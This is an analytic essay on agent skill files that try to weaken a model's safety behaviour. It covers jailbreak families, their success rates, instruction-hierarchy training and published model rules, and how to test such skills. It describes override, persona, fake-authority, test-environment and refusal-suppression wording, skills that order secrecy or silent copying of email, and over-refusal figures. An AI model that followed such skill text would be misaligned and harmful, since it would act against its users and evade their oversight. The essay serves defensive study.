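A skill can openly promise to remove a model's restrictions. Liu and colleagues, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues, and Jiang and colleagues have no category for this, and their definitions make these skills easy to overlook. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues, at Snyk, define prompt injection as hidden or deceptive instructions outside a skill's stated purpose. If a skill's stated purpose is to unlock the model, its instructions for doing so are neither hidden nor outside that purpose. Jiang and colleagues would have to classify such a skill by a kind of harm, such as cyber attacks, that it may never mention.

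The nearest documented cases come from skills that harm their users. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe three main techniques among the malicious skills they confirmed, one of which is to tell the agent to disable security measures and behave riskily. They don't say how many skills do this. They add that attackers who use this technique often gain nothing immediate from it and seem mostly to want to cause damage. This suggests that a search for stolen data will miss some authors who want agents to be less careful.

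By contrast, the skill with five overrides in Liu and colleagues' collection is advertised as a safety tool that keeps an AI truthful. Its instructions require the model to activate it and treat it as impossible to bypass. A user who wanted a more careful agent could have installed it because of its description. Its advertised purpose would place it among the protective skills, and only the body of the skill shows that it doesn't belong there.

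VirusTotal came closest to counting skills that tell agents not to disclose what they do, but it gives no total because legitimate skills also tell agents to do things silently or to write to memory, and it couldn't reliably tell the two kinds apart using simple rules. One skill in its data tells the agent that it may spend its free time on a website for agents without its owner needing to know, and has it save a reminder in its permanent memory to go back.

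## How the wording resembles known jailbreaks

Someone writing a skill to unlock a model can reuse wording from existing jailbreaks. Users have shared these online since OpenAI released ChatGPT, and the attacks tested in *Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) include four from a website where people voted for their favourites. Much of that wording can go into a SKILL.md file almost unchanged, because the same kind of model will read it. The context changes more than the wording, and it affects whether the wording works.

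### Six families of jailbreak

An author can try to override earlier instructions by telling the model that they no longer apply or that the new text outranks them. This exploits models' training to accept corrections, which they need because people change their minds during a conversation. In a skill file, the author may write that the skill is compulsory, that its steps come before all others, and that nobody may switch it off. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues list phrases that cancel earlier instructions among the typical signs of prompt injection in skills. Some authors also add threats. Liu and colleagues found 33 instances of coercive language in the malicious skills they studied, and they recommend that scanners look for wording that treats any departure from the instructions as a severe violation.

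A less direct method is to assign a persona, where the author asks the model to answer as a character who has no rules. Models learn to stay in character from the fiction and dialogue in their training text, and developers also train them to follow detailed instructions about tone and manner. "DAN", a widely shared jailbreak of this kind, gave detailed directions for playing the part. A persona looks natural in a skill because an honest author may well begin by casting the agent as a character, such as a strict copy editor. A hostile author only has to add that this character never refuses requests or gives warnings. Liu and colleagues don't count personas separately, so it is unclear how often skill authors use them.

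Models also learn to give some speakers more weight than others, above all the developer and the company running the agent. A skill's author can exploit this by posing as either, or by citing a policy that supposedly permits what the model would normally refuse. Such a claim is unconvincing in a chat window, since a developer has little reason to type messages into its own product. It is more plausible in a skill, because the harness often puts the skill's header where the operator's instructions go. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues list imitation system messages as another typical sign of injection. The defensive prompt in *Dynamic Malicious Skills in Agentic AI* gives skills no authority. It classes their text as documentation, and instructs an agent that finds such a claim to use only the skill's documented script and tell the user what it flagged.

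Authors who claim that the situation is a test, a security exercise or a debugging session rely on the model to conclude that nothing real is at stake and a dangerous action would harm nobody. The model has some reason to believe this, because developers do run models in simulated environments and a model often can't check whether it is in one. In a skill, an author can state the claim as a plain fact about the agent's surroundings, just as an honest author might state which operating system a script needs.

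Wei and colleagues coined the name "refusal suppression" for attacks that forbid the phrases models use to refuse. These attacks needn't mention safety. They only set style rules that ban apologies, disclaimers and other wording normally found in refusals. They exploit the model's training to follow formatting instructions. Skills contain many such instructions, and plenty of people want short answers without disclaimers, so refusal suppression is hard to spot in a skill file.

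A ban on refusal phrases may also affect an agent differently from a chatbot. A chatbot refuses in words, but an agent has to refuse by not acting, and what it says can differ from what it does. In *LITMUS*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested six models on dangerous computer operations and found that in about 3% to 5% of cases, the model refused in words after the operation had gone through. The ban could therefore remove an agent's warning without changing its actions.

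A professional pretext gives the model a respectable reason to help by describing the user as a doctor, researcher or security tester and the request as part of the job. It exploits the model's training to be helpful, and also that context properly changes what a good answer is. A nurse, for example, may need to know which dose of a drug is dangerous. In a skill, the pretext can be the description itself, and it is often true. Liu and colleagues examined and cleared some skills that were real tools for testing a network's defences, so a reader can't tell from the wording whether the stated purpose is genuine.

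Some safety-suppressing text belongs to none of these families. Someone who jailbreaks a chatbot is its user and has no reason to make it hide anything from the user, but the publisher of a malicious skill does. Of the 164 instances in Liu and colleagues' breakdown of agent-hijacking techniques, 128 are overrides, safety bypasses or coercive language, all of which could appear in a chat jailbreak. The other 36 are orders to keep something secret, to act silently or not to consult the user, which would be pointless in a chat jailbreak. The breakdown doesn't agree with the paper's other counts, so the proportion is rough. Still, skill text resembles jailbreaks most closely where it is meant to stop the model from refusing, and much less where it is meant to stop the model from asking for confirmation or disclosing what it does.

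### Why safety training gives way

Wei and colleagues offered two explanations for why jailbreaks work, which they called competing objectives and mismatched generalisation.

Developers train one model to continue text plausibly, follow instructions and stay safe, and these objectives can compete. A jailbreaker writes a message to which a refusal would be a poor answer by the first two standards. In refusal suppression, for example, the message tells the model not to use the words that usually open a refusal. Because the model is trained to follow instructions, it is less likely to begin with those words, so it begins some other way. It then carries on to the end of the answer because it is also trained on ordinary text, where a writer who has started to answer a question rarely breaks off to refuse.

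The researchers tested this on 32 harmful requests taken from OpenAI's and Anthropic's safety testing, and labelled every answer by hand. GPT-4 answered 3% of the requests when asked directly, 25% when also told not to use refusal phrases, and none when the rules were reversed, for example by encouraging apologies. In a related attack, GPT-4 answered 22% when told to open with a cheerful agreement and 6% when told to open with a plain greeting. The gap between 22% and 6% is only five answers, but both comparisons suggest that the content of the added instruction matters, not just its presence.

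Mismatched generalisation occurs when a model has abilities that its safety training didn't cover, because it learns from far more general text than safety examples. Wei and colleagues wrote requests in Base64, a code that turns data into strings of letters and digits. GPT-4 could read the code and answered 34% of the requests. GPT-3.5 Turbo, a weaker model, mostly failed to understand them and so revealed almost nothing. A more capable model can therefore be easier to attack. The researchers concluded that larger models would not solve the problem, and argued that safety measures need to be as sophisticated as the model they protect.

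Combinations of techniques worked best. One got GPT-4 to answer 94% of the requests, and another got Claude v1.3, Anthropic's model at the time, to answer 84%. Without using any code, one popular attack that combined a persona with detailed instructions and a required opening got GPT-4 to answer 75%. Claude refused every time, apparently because Anthropic had trained it to refuse harmful role play. (The paper says that no role play worked on Claude, though its results give 9% for one variant.) That training didn't protect Claude from other kinds of attack, and at least one attack succeeded on it for each of the 32 requests.

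The researchers could not confirm their explanations directly because neither company had published enough about its training. They could only show that attacks designed on these principles worked and that altered versions worked less well.

### How later research uses the account

Researchers still rely on both explanations, but neither is firmly established. *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) calls them a prominent hypothesis and adds that nobody yet understands well why safeguards fail against particular attacks. Its taxonomy is meant to make the account more precise by sorting weaknesses by the kinds of language that different stages of training covered.

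*Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) tests mismatched generalisation. A model that resists several techniques separately may still fail when an attacker combines them, because the combination is less like anything in its safety training. The paper presents its experiments as confirming this. If it is right, skill authors have a reason to combine techniques, and some already do. In the email skill that adds a hidden recipient, Liu and colleagues found an override, coercive language, and orders to maintain secrecy and work silently, all within a few lines.

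The meaning of "competing objectives" has also widened. Wei and colleagues used it for a conflict between safety and two kinds of training, in predicting text and in following instructions. Both later papers use it for a conflict between being helpful and being safe. In this wider sense, the idea also explains professional pretexts, which Wei and colleagues did not test as a separate family. There is recent evidence that invented settings work on agents as well as chatbots. In an experiment described in *Do LLMs Know Their Vulnerable Scenarios?* (2026), researchers rewrote 176 harmful requests to fit such settings, and an agent using Qwen3.5-9B, a small open model, then completed more of the harmful work, which took several steps with real tools.

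### The same pretexts in a chat and in a skill

The percentages from 2023 are out of date because they describe models that developers have long since replaced. Zhang and colleagues provide newer figures, and they tried similar pretexts in both chat messages and skill files.

The researchers collected 117 operations that could damage or expose a computer, such as stopping its remote login service or emailing a password token to an unknown address. A simulated user asked an agent to carry out each one and said yes if the agent asked for confirmation. A separate program then checked whether the operation had happened and restored the machine before the next test. In some versions, the user's message claimed that the request was part of an authorised security exercise or that the agent was in a debugging session. In others, the user asked plainly, but the researchers had installed one of two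 skills. One said that the agent was in a test environment, and the other gave it the role of an executor with raised privileges and no restrictions.

The table gives the share of operations carried out by two models running in Hermes Agent, an open-source agent similar to OpenClaw.

| Version | DeepSeek-V3.2 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Plain request | 75.5% | 46.7% |
| Security exercise, claimed in chat | 84.1% | 0.6% |
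| Debugging session, claimed in chat | 79.5% | 1.7% |
| Test environment, claimed in a skill | 83.5% | 64.7% |
| Unrestricted executor, assigned in a skill | 82.1% | 64.1% |
| Instruction placed in a local file | 80.3% | 36.5% |
| Instruction placed on a web page | 83.2% | 30.8% |

Claude carried out almost half of the operations when the user simply asked, but almost none when the user added a story about authorised exercises. A server's owner may have good reasons to stop its remote login service, so a plain request to do so can look innocent, and adding the story makes it look like an attack. Zhang and colleagues also conclude that such claims set off Claude's safety training. When a similar claim appeared in a skill, Claude carried out more operations than it did without any attack.

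DeepSeek-V3.2, an open model, complied slightly more often in every version, by 4 to 9 points. The smallest of these increases may be chance, because its results for plain requests varied by about 4 points from run to run. The pattern for chat claims and skills was the same in OpenClaw, the researchers' main test environment. Compared with plain requests, skills raised both models' compliance rates, while chat claims lowered Claude's.

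In the experiment, Claude Sonnet 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, almost completely resisted open claims of a test or debugging session, but DeepSeek-V3.2 did not. The experiment didn't cover plain overrides, banned phrases or older-style personas in chat, and a result for one Anthropic model may not hold for other companies' models.

The skill format also accounts for less than the full rise from 0.6% to 64.7%. The skill and the chat message had different wording, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of where the claim appeared. The researchers don't report a version with a harmless skill installed, and ordinary skills can make agents less safe too. *Can Benign Skills Induce Misaligned Behavior in LLM Agents?* (2026) found an average effect of 6.1 points. That is about a third of the rise Zhang and colleagues measured for Claude over plain requests, though the two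 studies used different tasks.

They attribute the success of skills to agents' trust in material they load as part of their work. The last two rows of the table fit this poorly, because Claude complied less often when its instructions came from a file or a web page, though in OpenClaw it complied slightly more often. However, the file or page contained the dangerous instruction itself, while the skill only prepared the agent for a request that the user then made. It may be easier to get a model to accept a false setting than orders from a web page.

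### What a skill changes for attackers and defenders

The harness loads a skill before the user makes the harmful request, which probably helps attackers. In 2023, Wei and colleagues gave GPT-4 the same persona jailbreak in two positions. When the persona was in the user's message, GPT-4 refused all 32 requests. When they put it in the system prompt and sent the request in an ordinary message, GPT-4 answered 53%. A skill's header usually has a position comparable to the system prompt's, but an elaborate persona would need the space of the body, which usually has a lower position. The GPT-4 result also predates efforts to train models to rank instructions by source.

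A skill author writes before the user makes a request, so they can't disguise that request. The strongest combinations of attacks in *Jailbroken* included encoding the harmful request so that safety training would miss it. If a user types the request in plain English, the model sees it undisguised, whatever the skill said earlier. A user who installs an unlocking skill on purpose can also encode the request themselves.

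Mismatched generalisation could still help the skill's author in another way, because safety training may contain few examples of a harmful request that follows a long and mostly sensible skill file. Claude's results fit that explanation, but they fit equally well if Claude recognises the situation and gives skills more authority than it gives a stranger's story in chat. A developer would address the first problem with more varied training examples and the second by giving skill text less authority.

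A skill's author is usually someone other than the user. A user who doesn't know about the text can't object to it, but the author isn't there to respond if the model refuses. A person in a chat can read a refusal and try another approach, and Wei and colleagues' figures suggest how much this helps. Banning refusal phrases got GPT-4 to answer 25% of the requests, while an attacker free to switch between 28 methods could have got answers to all of them. A skill's author has to choose one text for every model and every request, though they can recover part of the advantage by testing it on their own agent first and revising it later.

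A chat jailbreak only has to persuade a model, but a person may also read a skill before installing it, and may be alarmed by language forceful enough to override a model's rules. The publisher of the 85 templated skills in Liu and colleagues' collection tried to reassure such readers. Every one of those skills contains the same 26 lines, which include an assurance that the user's credentials never leave the machine. Schmotz and colleagues expected many users of skills to be non-technical, and those users will find such assurances hard to check.

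A skill can keep affecting later tasks, so one successful sentence in a skill may be far more useful to an attacker than one successful chat message. Jailbreak wording already suits skills because it seldom depends on the request. Zhang and colleagues used the same skill files for all 117 operations. They reset the machine after each one, though, so their results don't show whether the effect lasts through a long conversation.

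A skill's permanence can also make the attack easier to notice. In *Jailbroken*, Claude v1.3 recognised persona attacks so readily that it refused even a harmless question when it came with one. If a current model reacted the same way to a skill, the agent would start refusing ordinary work, and the user would soon remove the skill.

The hostile text sits among useful instructions. In the altered PowerPoint skill that Liu and colleagues found in a registry, the three added lines made up 0.6% of the file. Wei and colleagues point out that developers penalise models for refusing harmless instructions, so training favours following any line that looks like part of the job. A ban on disclaimers, or a statement that the files are test data, should therefore work better than a persona without rules, which would stand out in a PDF skill. Zhang and colleagues used general-purpose attack files, so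 their results can't show how much the forty lines about PDF forms would help an attack.

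## How models are trained to rank instructions, and where skills strain that

When an agent opens a skill, its behaviour depends on how much weight the model gives to a stranger's instructions. Developers train models to refuse certain requests whoever makes them, and to rank some people's instructions above others'. Both methods are older than skills, and the ranking fits skills badly.

### How developers train refusal

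Developers train models to refuse requests partly with examples of good answers and partly with preference feedback. For the feedback, people compare two of the model's answers, and the developer trains a second model to predict which one they would choose. The developer then trains the original model to produce answers that the second model scores highly. Both methods show the model which particular answers are good without stating the rule behind them, so its training may not carry over to an unfamiliar kind of request.

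Developers have since put written rules into training. In Anthropic's method, Constitutional AI, the model critiques and revises its own answers against a set of principles, so training relies less on human feedback (Fortune, 2026). Anthropic's 2023 list of principles drew on sources including the UN's Universal Declaration of Human Rights and Apple's terms of service. *Deliberative Alignment* (Guan et al., 2024) describes OpenAI's method, which teaches a model the text of its safety rules and trains it to reason about them before answering. If a skill claims that some policy permits a dangerous task, a model trained this way can compare the claim with the policy it learned, though it may not do so.

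A model represents text as long lists of numbers called activations. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi et al., 2024) compares the activations that harmful and harmless requests produce in 13 open chat models, and reports that the average difference between them largely controls whether a model refuses. When the researchers removed that component from the activations, the models stopped refusing harmful requests, and when they added it, the models refused harmless ones.

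Recognising harm appears to be separate from refusing. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (Zhao et al., 2025) found that some jailbreaks make a model less likely to refuse without removing its internal representation of the request as harmful. A skill that forbids refusals might work the same way, so that the model recognises the harm but complies anyway. Both studies predate skills, though, and concern refusal. An agent's habit of asking before it deletes something may have a different basis.

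### Ranking instructions by their source

Refusal training covers what a person asks for, but it gives a model little help when two people's instructions conflict, as when a company tells its chatbot to discuss only cars and a customer tells it to discuss gardening. Wallace, Xiao and colleagues (2024) argued in *The Instruction Hierarchy* that jailbreaks and prompt injections succeed largely because models give every instruction the same priority. They compared this to a computer that gives every program full control of the machine, whatever its source.

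One proposed ranking puts system messages first, then user messages, then the output of tools, such as web pages. A model should follow a lower-ranked instruction if it is aligned with the higher-ranked ones. Otherwise it should ignore the instruction, or refuse if there is nothing else it can do. For example, a car sales chatbot should speak Spanish if a customer asks, but should not obey an order to sell the customer a car for a dollar.

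To teach the first kind of case, the researchers had a model write requests with several parts, such as one for a twenty-line poem in Spanish, and split each request between the system message and the user's message. They trained the target model to answer as if the whole request had been in the system message. For the second kind, a model wrote rules for a chatbot, such as never giving legal advice, and messages meant to trick the chatbot into breaking them. The researchers trained the target model to answer as if it had not seen the trick. For web pages, they trained an attacking model to plant distracting instructions in search results, and trained the target model to answer as if those instructions weren't there.

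After this training, GPT-3.5 Turbo was 63% better at keeping its system prompt secret. Its resistance to jailbreaks rose by more than 30%, although the training included no jailbreaks. It also ignored or refused some harmless requests, a problem the researchers expected to fix with more training data.

As a simplification, Wallace and colleagues treated every instruction a model meets while browsing or using a tool as misaligned. They knew this wasn't strictly true, since a web page may reasonably invite the reader to click for a basketball score. The simplification matters a great deal for skills because an agent often opens a skill with its file-reading tool. A model that had fully learned to treat such instructions as misaligned would ignore all forty lines of a skill about filling in PDF forms.

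### Later versions and their results

OpenAI has since added a level for developers, the people who build products on its models, between its own system messages and the user. Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026), in *IH-Challenge*, state the ranking as a formal rule. Let $B_0$ be the set of all possible answers. Take the sources in order (system, developer, user, tool), and let $C_i$ be the answers that satisfy source $i$. Then

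$$B_i = \begin{cases} B_{i-1} \cap C_i & \text{if } B_{i-1} \cap C_i \neq \emptyset \\ B_{i-1} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Each source of instructions can narrow the set of responses allowed by the sources ranked above it. If its instructions would rule out every remaining response, the model ignores them. For example, if the system message forbids revealing a PIN, the model will answer in Spanish when a user asks it to, but it won't reveal the PIN.

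The researchers built simple training tasks, such as keeping a PIN secret or including the word "kiwi", so that a short program could mark each answer. The tasks are hard because of a conflicting message, which an attacking model without safety guardrails writes, tries on the model in training and revises based on the result. Its attacks get harder as the other model improves. In other tasks, the request only looks forbidden. For example, the system message may state that a password isn't confidential, and the model fails if it refuses to reveal the password.

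The researchers trained GPT-5-Mini on these tasks, and its average score across 16 tests of robustness rose from 84.1% to 94.1%. With a safety policy in the system message, its rate of unsafe behaviour fell from 6.6% to 0.7%, and it remained about as helpful. Its score on an internal set of prompt injections against agents rose from 44% to 100%, though those attacks were fixed in advance. The training made some other results slightly worse. For example, people preferred the model's answers to those of o1, an older OpenAI model, 66% of the time, down from 71%. Helpfulness on the safety tests was 77% with the full set of training tasks, but 61% when the researchers left out the tasks that only look forbidden.

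People could still break the trained model. Guo and colleagues paid 127 remote workers, with bounties for success, to keep refining their attacks. The workers succeeded on 36.2% of tasks against the original model and 11.7% against the trained one, or 7.1% when a second copy of the trained model checked the answers. The researchers also trained another model to attack the trained one, and its attacks became steadily more successful.

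Wu and colleagues (2024) label the source of each instruction in the model's internal representation of the text. Zheng and colleagues (2025) train models on conflicting instructions and use a program to grade the responses, much as in *IH-Challenge*, but with fixed attacks. Guo and colleagues think the version with fixed attacks is more likely to produce needless refusals.

All this training depends on the harness labelling text correctly. *When Context Gets Root* (2026) warns that a model will give more weight to any text under a privileged label, even if the text doesn't belong there. Ordinary training data strengthens this effect because the models in its examples almost always obey the system message. *Many-Tier Instruction Hierarchy in LLM Agents* (2026) objects that there are too few labels and that developers fix the set of labels during training. A single message can contain several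 instructions that deserve different amounts of trust, and none of the usual labels describes a skill that a stranger wrote and the user installed.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic publish

Both companies publish rules for their models that rank instructions and specify which default behaviours people may change. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (October 2025 version) sorts instructions into five levels of authority and gives a further group of texts no authority.

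| Level | Where the instructions come from | Who can change a default at this level |
|---|---|---|
| Root | The Model Spec only | Nobody in a conversation |
| System | The Model Spec or OpenAI's system messages | OpenAI |
| Developer | The Model Spec or the developer's messages | Developers, explicitly |
| User | The Model Spec or the user's messages | Users and developers, explicitly |
| Guideline | The Model Spec | Users and developers, even by implication |
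| No authority | Tool output, quoted text, files marked as untrusted | Does not apply |

Whether a change is explicit or implied will matter for skills. A guideline can be changed by implication, as when a user asks the model to talk like a realistic pirate and so changes the guideline against swearing without mentioning it. A user-level default changes only when someone explicitly asks.

Under the same rules, a model should ignore instructions in tool output "unless an applicable higher-level instruction delegates authority to it". The model also must not let lower-level text affect how it interprets higher-level rules, whether that text contains orders or moral arguments.

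OpenAI issued a new version on 29 October 2026. The list of changes includes an update to this chain of command, according to Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026). The blogger thezvi compared the two versions in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* and found the ranking fundamentally unchanged. However, the rule about controlling and communicating side effects, such as unrequested changes to files, moved from root level to user level. A new section also requires the model to support human oversight and make its actions legible. Both changes describe how OpenAI intends its models to behave. OpenAI acknowledges that its current models don't yet fully reflect the document, according to CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines*.

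Anthropic recognises three "principals" whose instructions Claude should act on: Anthropic itself, the operators who build products on its models, and users. *Claude's Constitution* (January 2026) relies mainly on Claude's judgement but also sets out some things Claude should never do. Claude should treat instructions in a shared email or a search result as information, not as commands. Operators can change Claude's defaults within Anthropic's usage policies, and users can change some of them too. Claude should examine a request to relax its behaviour more closely than a request to be careful. An operator can restrict what Claude does for users but can't turn it against their basic interests.

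Thezvi contrasts OpenAI's approach, based on rules of action, with Anthropic's, based on character. Both treat text from third parties similarly, since neither gives instructions on a web page any authority.

### Why a skill fits none of the levels

A person who installs a PDF skill wants the agent to follow the skill's instructions, so the skill is useless if the agent ignores them because a stranger wrote them. But an agent that obeys every line lets that stranger control it.

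Schmotz, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues (2026), in *SKILL-INJECT*, argue that skills undermine both the prompt injection defences that search data for instructions and the stricter ones that let an agent plan its actions only from trusted sources, such as the user's request. The stricter defences conflict with the purpose of a skill, which is to add steps the user didn't spell out. The remaining option is to tell good instructions from bad ones, which can depend on facts outside the skill file. For example, an order to copy documents to a server is a sensible backup if the company has approved the server and a leak if it hasn't.

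Message role labels don't settle how much authority a skill should have, because harnesses can deliver the same skill, installed by the same person, in different ways. Read literally, OpenAI's rules give a skill's body no authority of its own if it arrives as tool output, and the user's full authority if it arrives in a user message. If the harness puts the skill's header in the developer's message, the header outranks even the person who installed the skill.

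Safety behaviours such as asking before deleting files are often habits that nobody has written into the conversation, and the formal rule in *IH-Challenge* doesn't protect them. Suppose a user asks an agent to tidy a folder, and a skill tells it not to ask before deleting anything. If no higher-ranked instruction mentions asking, the two instructions are compatible, and under the rule the model should follow both. The agent could therefore obey the hierarchy and still delete four hundred photographs without asking. The training tasks don't cover this situation, because each begins with a clear higher-ranked instruction that the attacker tries to make the model break.

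### Borrowed authority

A more promising approach is to trace a skill's authority to its source. The skill's author is neither the product's developer nor its user, and has no standing to instruct the agent. The skill's authority must therefore come from the person who installed it, and people can't pass on authority they don't have. A user who may not order a model to help build a biological weapon can't authorise that order by installing a file that contains it. OpenAI's provision for delegated authority fits this argument, because it lets only higher-level instructions delegate authority.

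The most authority a skill can have depends on who installed it. A company that builds a skill into its product can give it a developer's authority, which is more than the product's users have. A skill that arrives inside a downloaded project can have at most the authority of the person who chose to trust the project, and that person may not know the skill is there.

A skill can't have more authority than the user who installed it, even if it describes itself as compulsory or official. So if no user may waive a refusal, a skill can't waive it either, and nobody has to decide whether the skill's author is honest.

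However, the argument sets only an upper limit, and many safety behaviours fall below it. A user may tell an agent to stop asking for confirmation or to leave out a warning. It is much harder to say whether a user has done so by installing a skill with that instruction in its body.

There is a reasonable case that users who install a skill have approved the instructions in it. People often hand over decisions they don't want to examine, as when they leave a car with a mechanic. Users who install a skill rely on its author's knowledge in the same way, and they could have read the file. If an agent needed separate approval for each line, few people would bother with skills.

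The case against following such an instruction seems stronger the more the behaviour protects the installer. A confirmation before deletion protects the person who owns the files. To treat it as waived, the agent has to assume that this person agreed to give up the protection, based on a sentence that somebody else wrote and that they may never have seen. OpenAI's rules require an explicit instruction to change a user-level default, and it is hard to call a sentence an explicit instruction from someone who doesn't know it exists.

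A middle position is that a user who installs a skill approves only what a sensible person would expect from its description. A PDF skill could choose the fonts, the tools and the order of the steps, but it could not change how the agent treats other files. This works less well when the description is vague, and a hostile skill's author also writes its description. Still, if the author has to state in the description that the skill never asks before deleting, the user has a chance to notice.

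If the description doesn't settle the matter, the agent can consider how much harm a mistake would do. An unapproved deletion may be permanent, while an unnecessary question takes the user a few seconds to answer. The same reasoning supports Anthropic's closer scrutiny of requests to relax a behaviour, and lets an agent accept a skill's extra safety rules fairly readily, even when nobody has read those either.

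### Four skills under these rules

A skill for business letters might tell the agent to keep disclaimers short. Most disclaimers are a matter of style, and OpenAI removed most of its detailed style guidance in its October 2026 revision because, Infobae reports, it wants answers to adapt to each user's preferences. Someone who installs a skill for brisk letters has shown such a preference, so the agent can follow the instruction. The user can see the result and ask for a change if they dislike it.

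The instruction shouldn't extend to specific warnings. If a letter recommends taking two cold remedies that contain the same painkiller, a correct answer includes a warning about them, and a skill about letters gives no reason to think the user wants it left out. Anthropic sets a similar limit on users, who can ask Claude to stop suggesting professional help when they discuss personal troubles, but only if there are no signs of risk. Users also can't waive some disclosures, such as the statement of AI involvement that usage policies require for certain legal and medical work.

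The second skill tidies folders and tells the agent to delete files without confirmation. Since October 2026, OpenAI has classed the control of side effects as a user-level matter, so a user can give up this protection. Thezvi regrets the change but reports a Claude model's view that it makes little practical difference, given what users could already authorise. The agent still has to judge whether this user has authorised the deletions. Someone who installs a skill described as emptying the downloads folder every night has agreed to deletions in that folder. But if the instruction is buried in a skill for handling PDFs, the user hasn't agreed to it, and the agent should ask before deleting anything.

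Even real permission has limits. Clubic's *OpenAI veut que ChatGPT comprenne vos intentions* describes an example from the new rules in which a user lets the model pay a supplier's regular bills of under $5,000 without asking, but the model must still stop if there is a problem with the bank details. Likewise, a tidying agent that has permission to delete old downloads should stop if it finds what looks like the only copy of a tax return. If the user later asks to be consulted first, that request also overrides the skill, because a newer instruction replaces an older one of the same rank. A software maker can avoid relying on the model's judgement here by keeping human approval mandatory for destructive operations, as TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* recommends.

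The third skill tells the agent to hide some of its actions from the user. Users can ask for fewer reports, since they may not want a message about every temporary file. They can also agree to have information withheld, as when a student installs a tutoring skill and expects it to hold back the answers until they have tried the problem. In both cases the user knows roughly what they won't be told, and can ask about it.

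An order to copy every email to an outside address and never mention it is different. The user doesn't know there is anything to ask about, so they can hardly be said to have agreed to the silence. Concealment also keeps them from discovering the skill's other instructions and withdrawing their permission. OpenAI's requirement that a model make its actions legible also weighs against obeying such an order. So does Anthropic's rule that operators can't turn Claude against users, since a skill's author has a weaker claim to obedience than an operator. "Work silently" can mean either kind of silence, but the agent can resolve most of the doubt by staying quiet while it works and listing afterwards anything it sent, deleted or changed outside the task. It should always answer truthfully if the user asks.

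The last skill forbids all refusals. A user can't waive root-level rules, so the skill can't either, whether the user was tricked or installed it to get forbidden answers. But some refusals are defaults that a user may change, such as a reluctance to swear or to give harsh feedback on a novel, and the skill can change those. The formal rule from *IH-Challenge* handles both cases because it applies to one answer at a time. If the user wants a brutal review, the model can follow the skill's instruction because it conflicts with nothing ranked above it. The model ignores the instruction when the user wants help with a weapon, since no permitted answer would satisfy it.

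A skill's author can try to get round this result by changing what the model believes about its situation. The skill states that the agent is in a test environment where nothing is real, and because it doesn't forbid refusals, no instruction conflicts with a higher one. Zhang and colleagues found that this claim raised compliance in their experiments. The October 2026 rules address part of the problem at root level. According to thezvi, they require the model to treat the side effects of its actions as real, even when a task appears to be a simulation, unless it has explicit instructions otherwise. Thezvi finds it odd that the rule mentions only side effects, not direct effects. The exception also again raises the question of who may give explicit instructions. On the borrowed-authority argument, a line in an unread skill shouldn't count.

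## How to test whether a skill lowers refusals

Suppose someone finds a PDF skill with a line telling the agent never to decline a request, and wants to know whether the line has any effect. They need to make many requests in conversations that differ only in that line. If they just installed the skill and saw the agent comply with a harmful request, they couldn't tell whether the line was responsible. The agent might have complied without the skill, or because of the skill's forty other lines, which are about forms.

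### Three versions of each conversation

The tester sends every harmful request three times, each time in a new session. The first time, the agent has no skill. The second time, it has a neutral skill, such as one for PDFs, with a harmless passage added, perhaps about naming output files. The third time, it has the same skill, but with safety-suppressing text of equal length in place of the harmless passage. The model, system prompt, tools and settings stay the same throughout.

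The first version shows the model's usual behaviour, and the difference between the second and third is the effect of the text. A tester who compares the third version only with the first will attribute to the text any changes that an ordinary skill would also have caused.

Even harmless skills can make agents act unsafely more often. *Can Benign Skills Induce Misaligned Behavior in LLM Agents?* reports tests of five models on harmful tasks, with and without harmless skills. Skills that suited the task raised the share of runs containing an unsafe action by 10.3 points on average. (The 6.1 points mentioned earlier count only harmful tasks that the agent completed.) Agents took unsafe actions in 53.4% of runs with suitable skills, 43.4% with randomly chosen skills and 39.1% with unrelated descriptive text of the same length. Agents with no added text averaged about 43%, so length alone doesn't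 explain the increase. For one model, removing the step-by-step procedures from the skills lowered the rate by 8 to 19 points, depending on the set of tasks.

The best control is the same skill without the hostile line. If the tester instead compares a hostile PDF skill with a page of filler, the result mixes the effect of the hostile line with the effect of the skill's forty useful lines.

A test also needs more than one skill and more than one wording. A ban on refusing might lower refusals in a skill for security testers but not in a skill for PDFs, while a claim that the agent is in a test environment might do the reverse. Liu and colleagues found several kinds of text in public registries that tell a model to drop its safety behaviours. A tester should report results for each kind separately, because an average can hide one that works very well.

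The tester also has to record whether the agent opened the skill. According to *SkillHarm* (2026), agents that appeared to resist attacks had mostly never opened the file containing them. Yang et al. (2026), in *Towards a Risk Assessment of Malicious Skill Files in Coding Agents*, found that only about one in seven failed attacks on two coding agents ended in an explicit safety refusal. More often, the agent overlooked the hostile instruction or mentioned it without committing to it. A tester can ensure the agent sees the skill's body by loading it directly, as happens when a user picks a skill by name, and can separately measure how often the agent opens the skill unprompted.

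### Choosing the requests

The test should use harmful requests that the model usually refuses, because a skill cannot lower a refusal rate that is already zero. Some should be near the borderline, where a small effect is most likely to be seen.

Familiar wording can also make a model look more robust than it is. *Adversarial Humanities Benchmark* (Galisai, Cifani and colleagues, 2026) rewrote harmful tasks from an industry test set in literary and scholarly styles to see whether models would still refuse them. The original versions succeeded only 3.84% of the time. A tester who uses only well-known requests is trying the skill against the requests that the model has probably been trained most to refuse.

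The test also needs harmless requests, including some that sound dangerous, such as how to kill a frozen program. A model that refuses these is over-refusing. Safety-suppressing text might increase over-refusal if the model treats it as a sign of an attack and becomes more cautious with every request. It might also reduce refusals of harmful and harmless requests together. *PsychoSafe* (2026) measured this trade-off in the other direction by adding a safety prompt to a model. Refusals of unsafe requests rose from 59.0% to 78.5%, but refusals of safe ones also rose from 13.2% to 24.0%. Someone who installs an unlocking skill because their model keeps refusing innocent questions may get fewer of those refusals but also lose protection, and a test with only harmful requests would miss the drop in over-refusal.

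### Scoring the answers

The refusal rate is the share of harmful requests that the model declines. It is easy to understand, but an answer that doesn't refuse isn't necessarily harmful. For example, a model asked to write a fraudulent email might agree but then give only general advice about knowing the audience.

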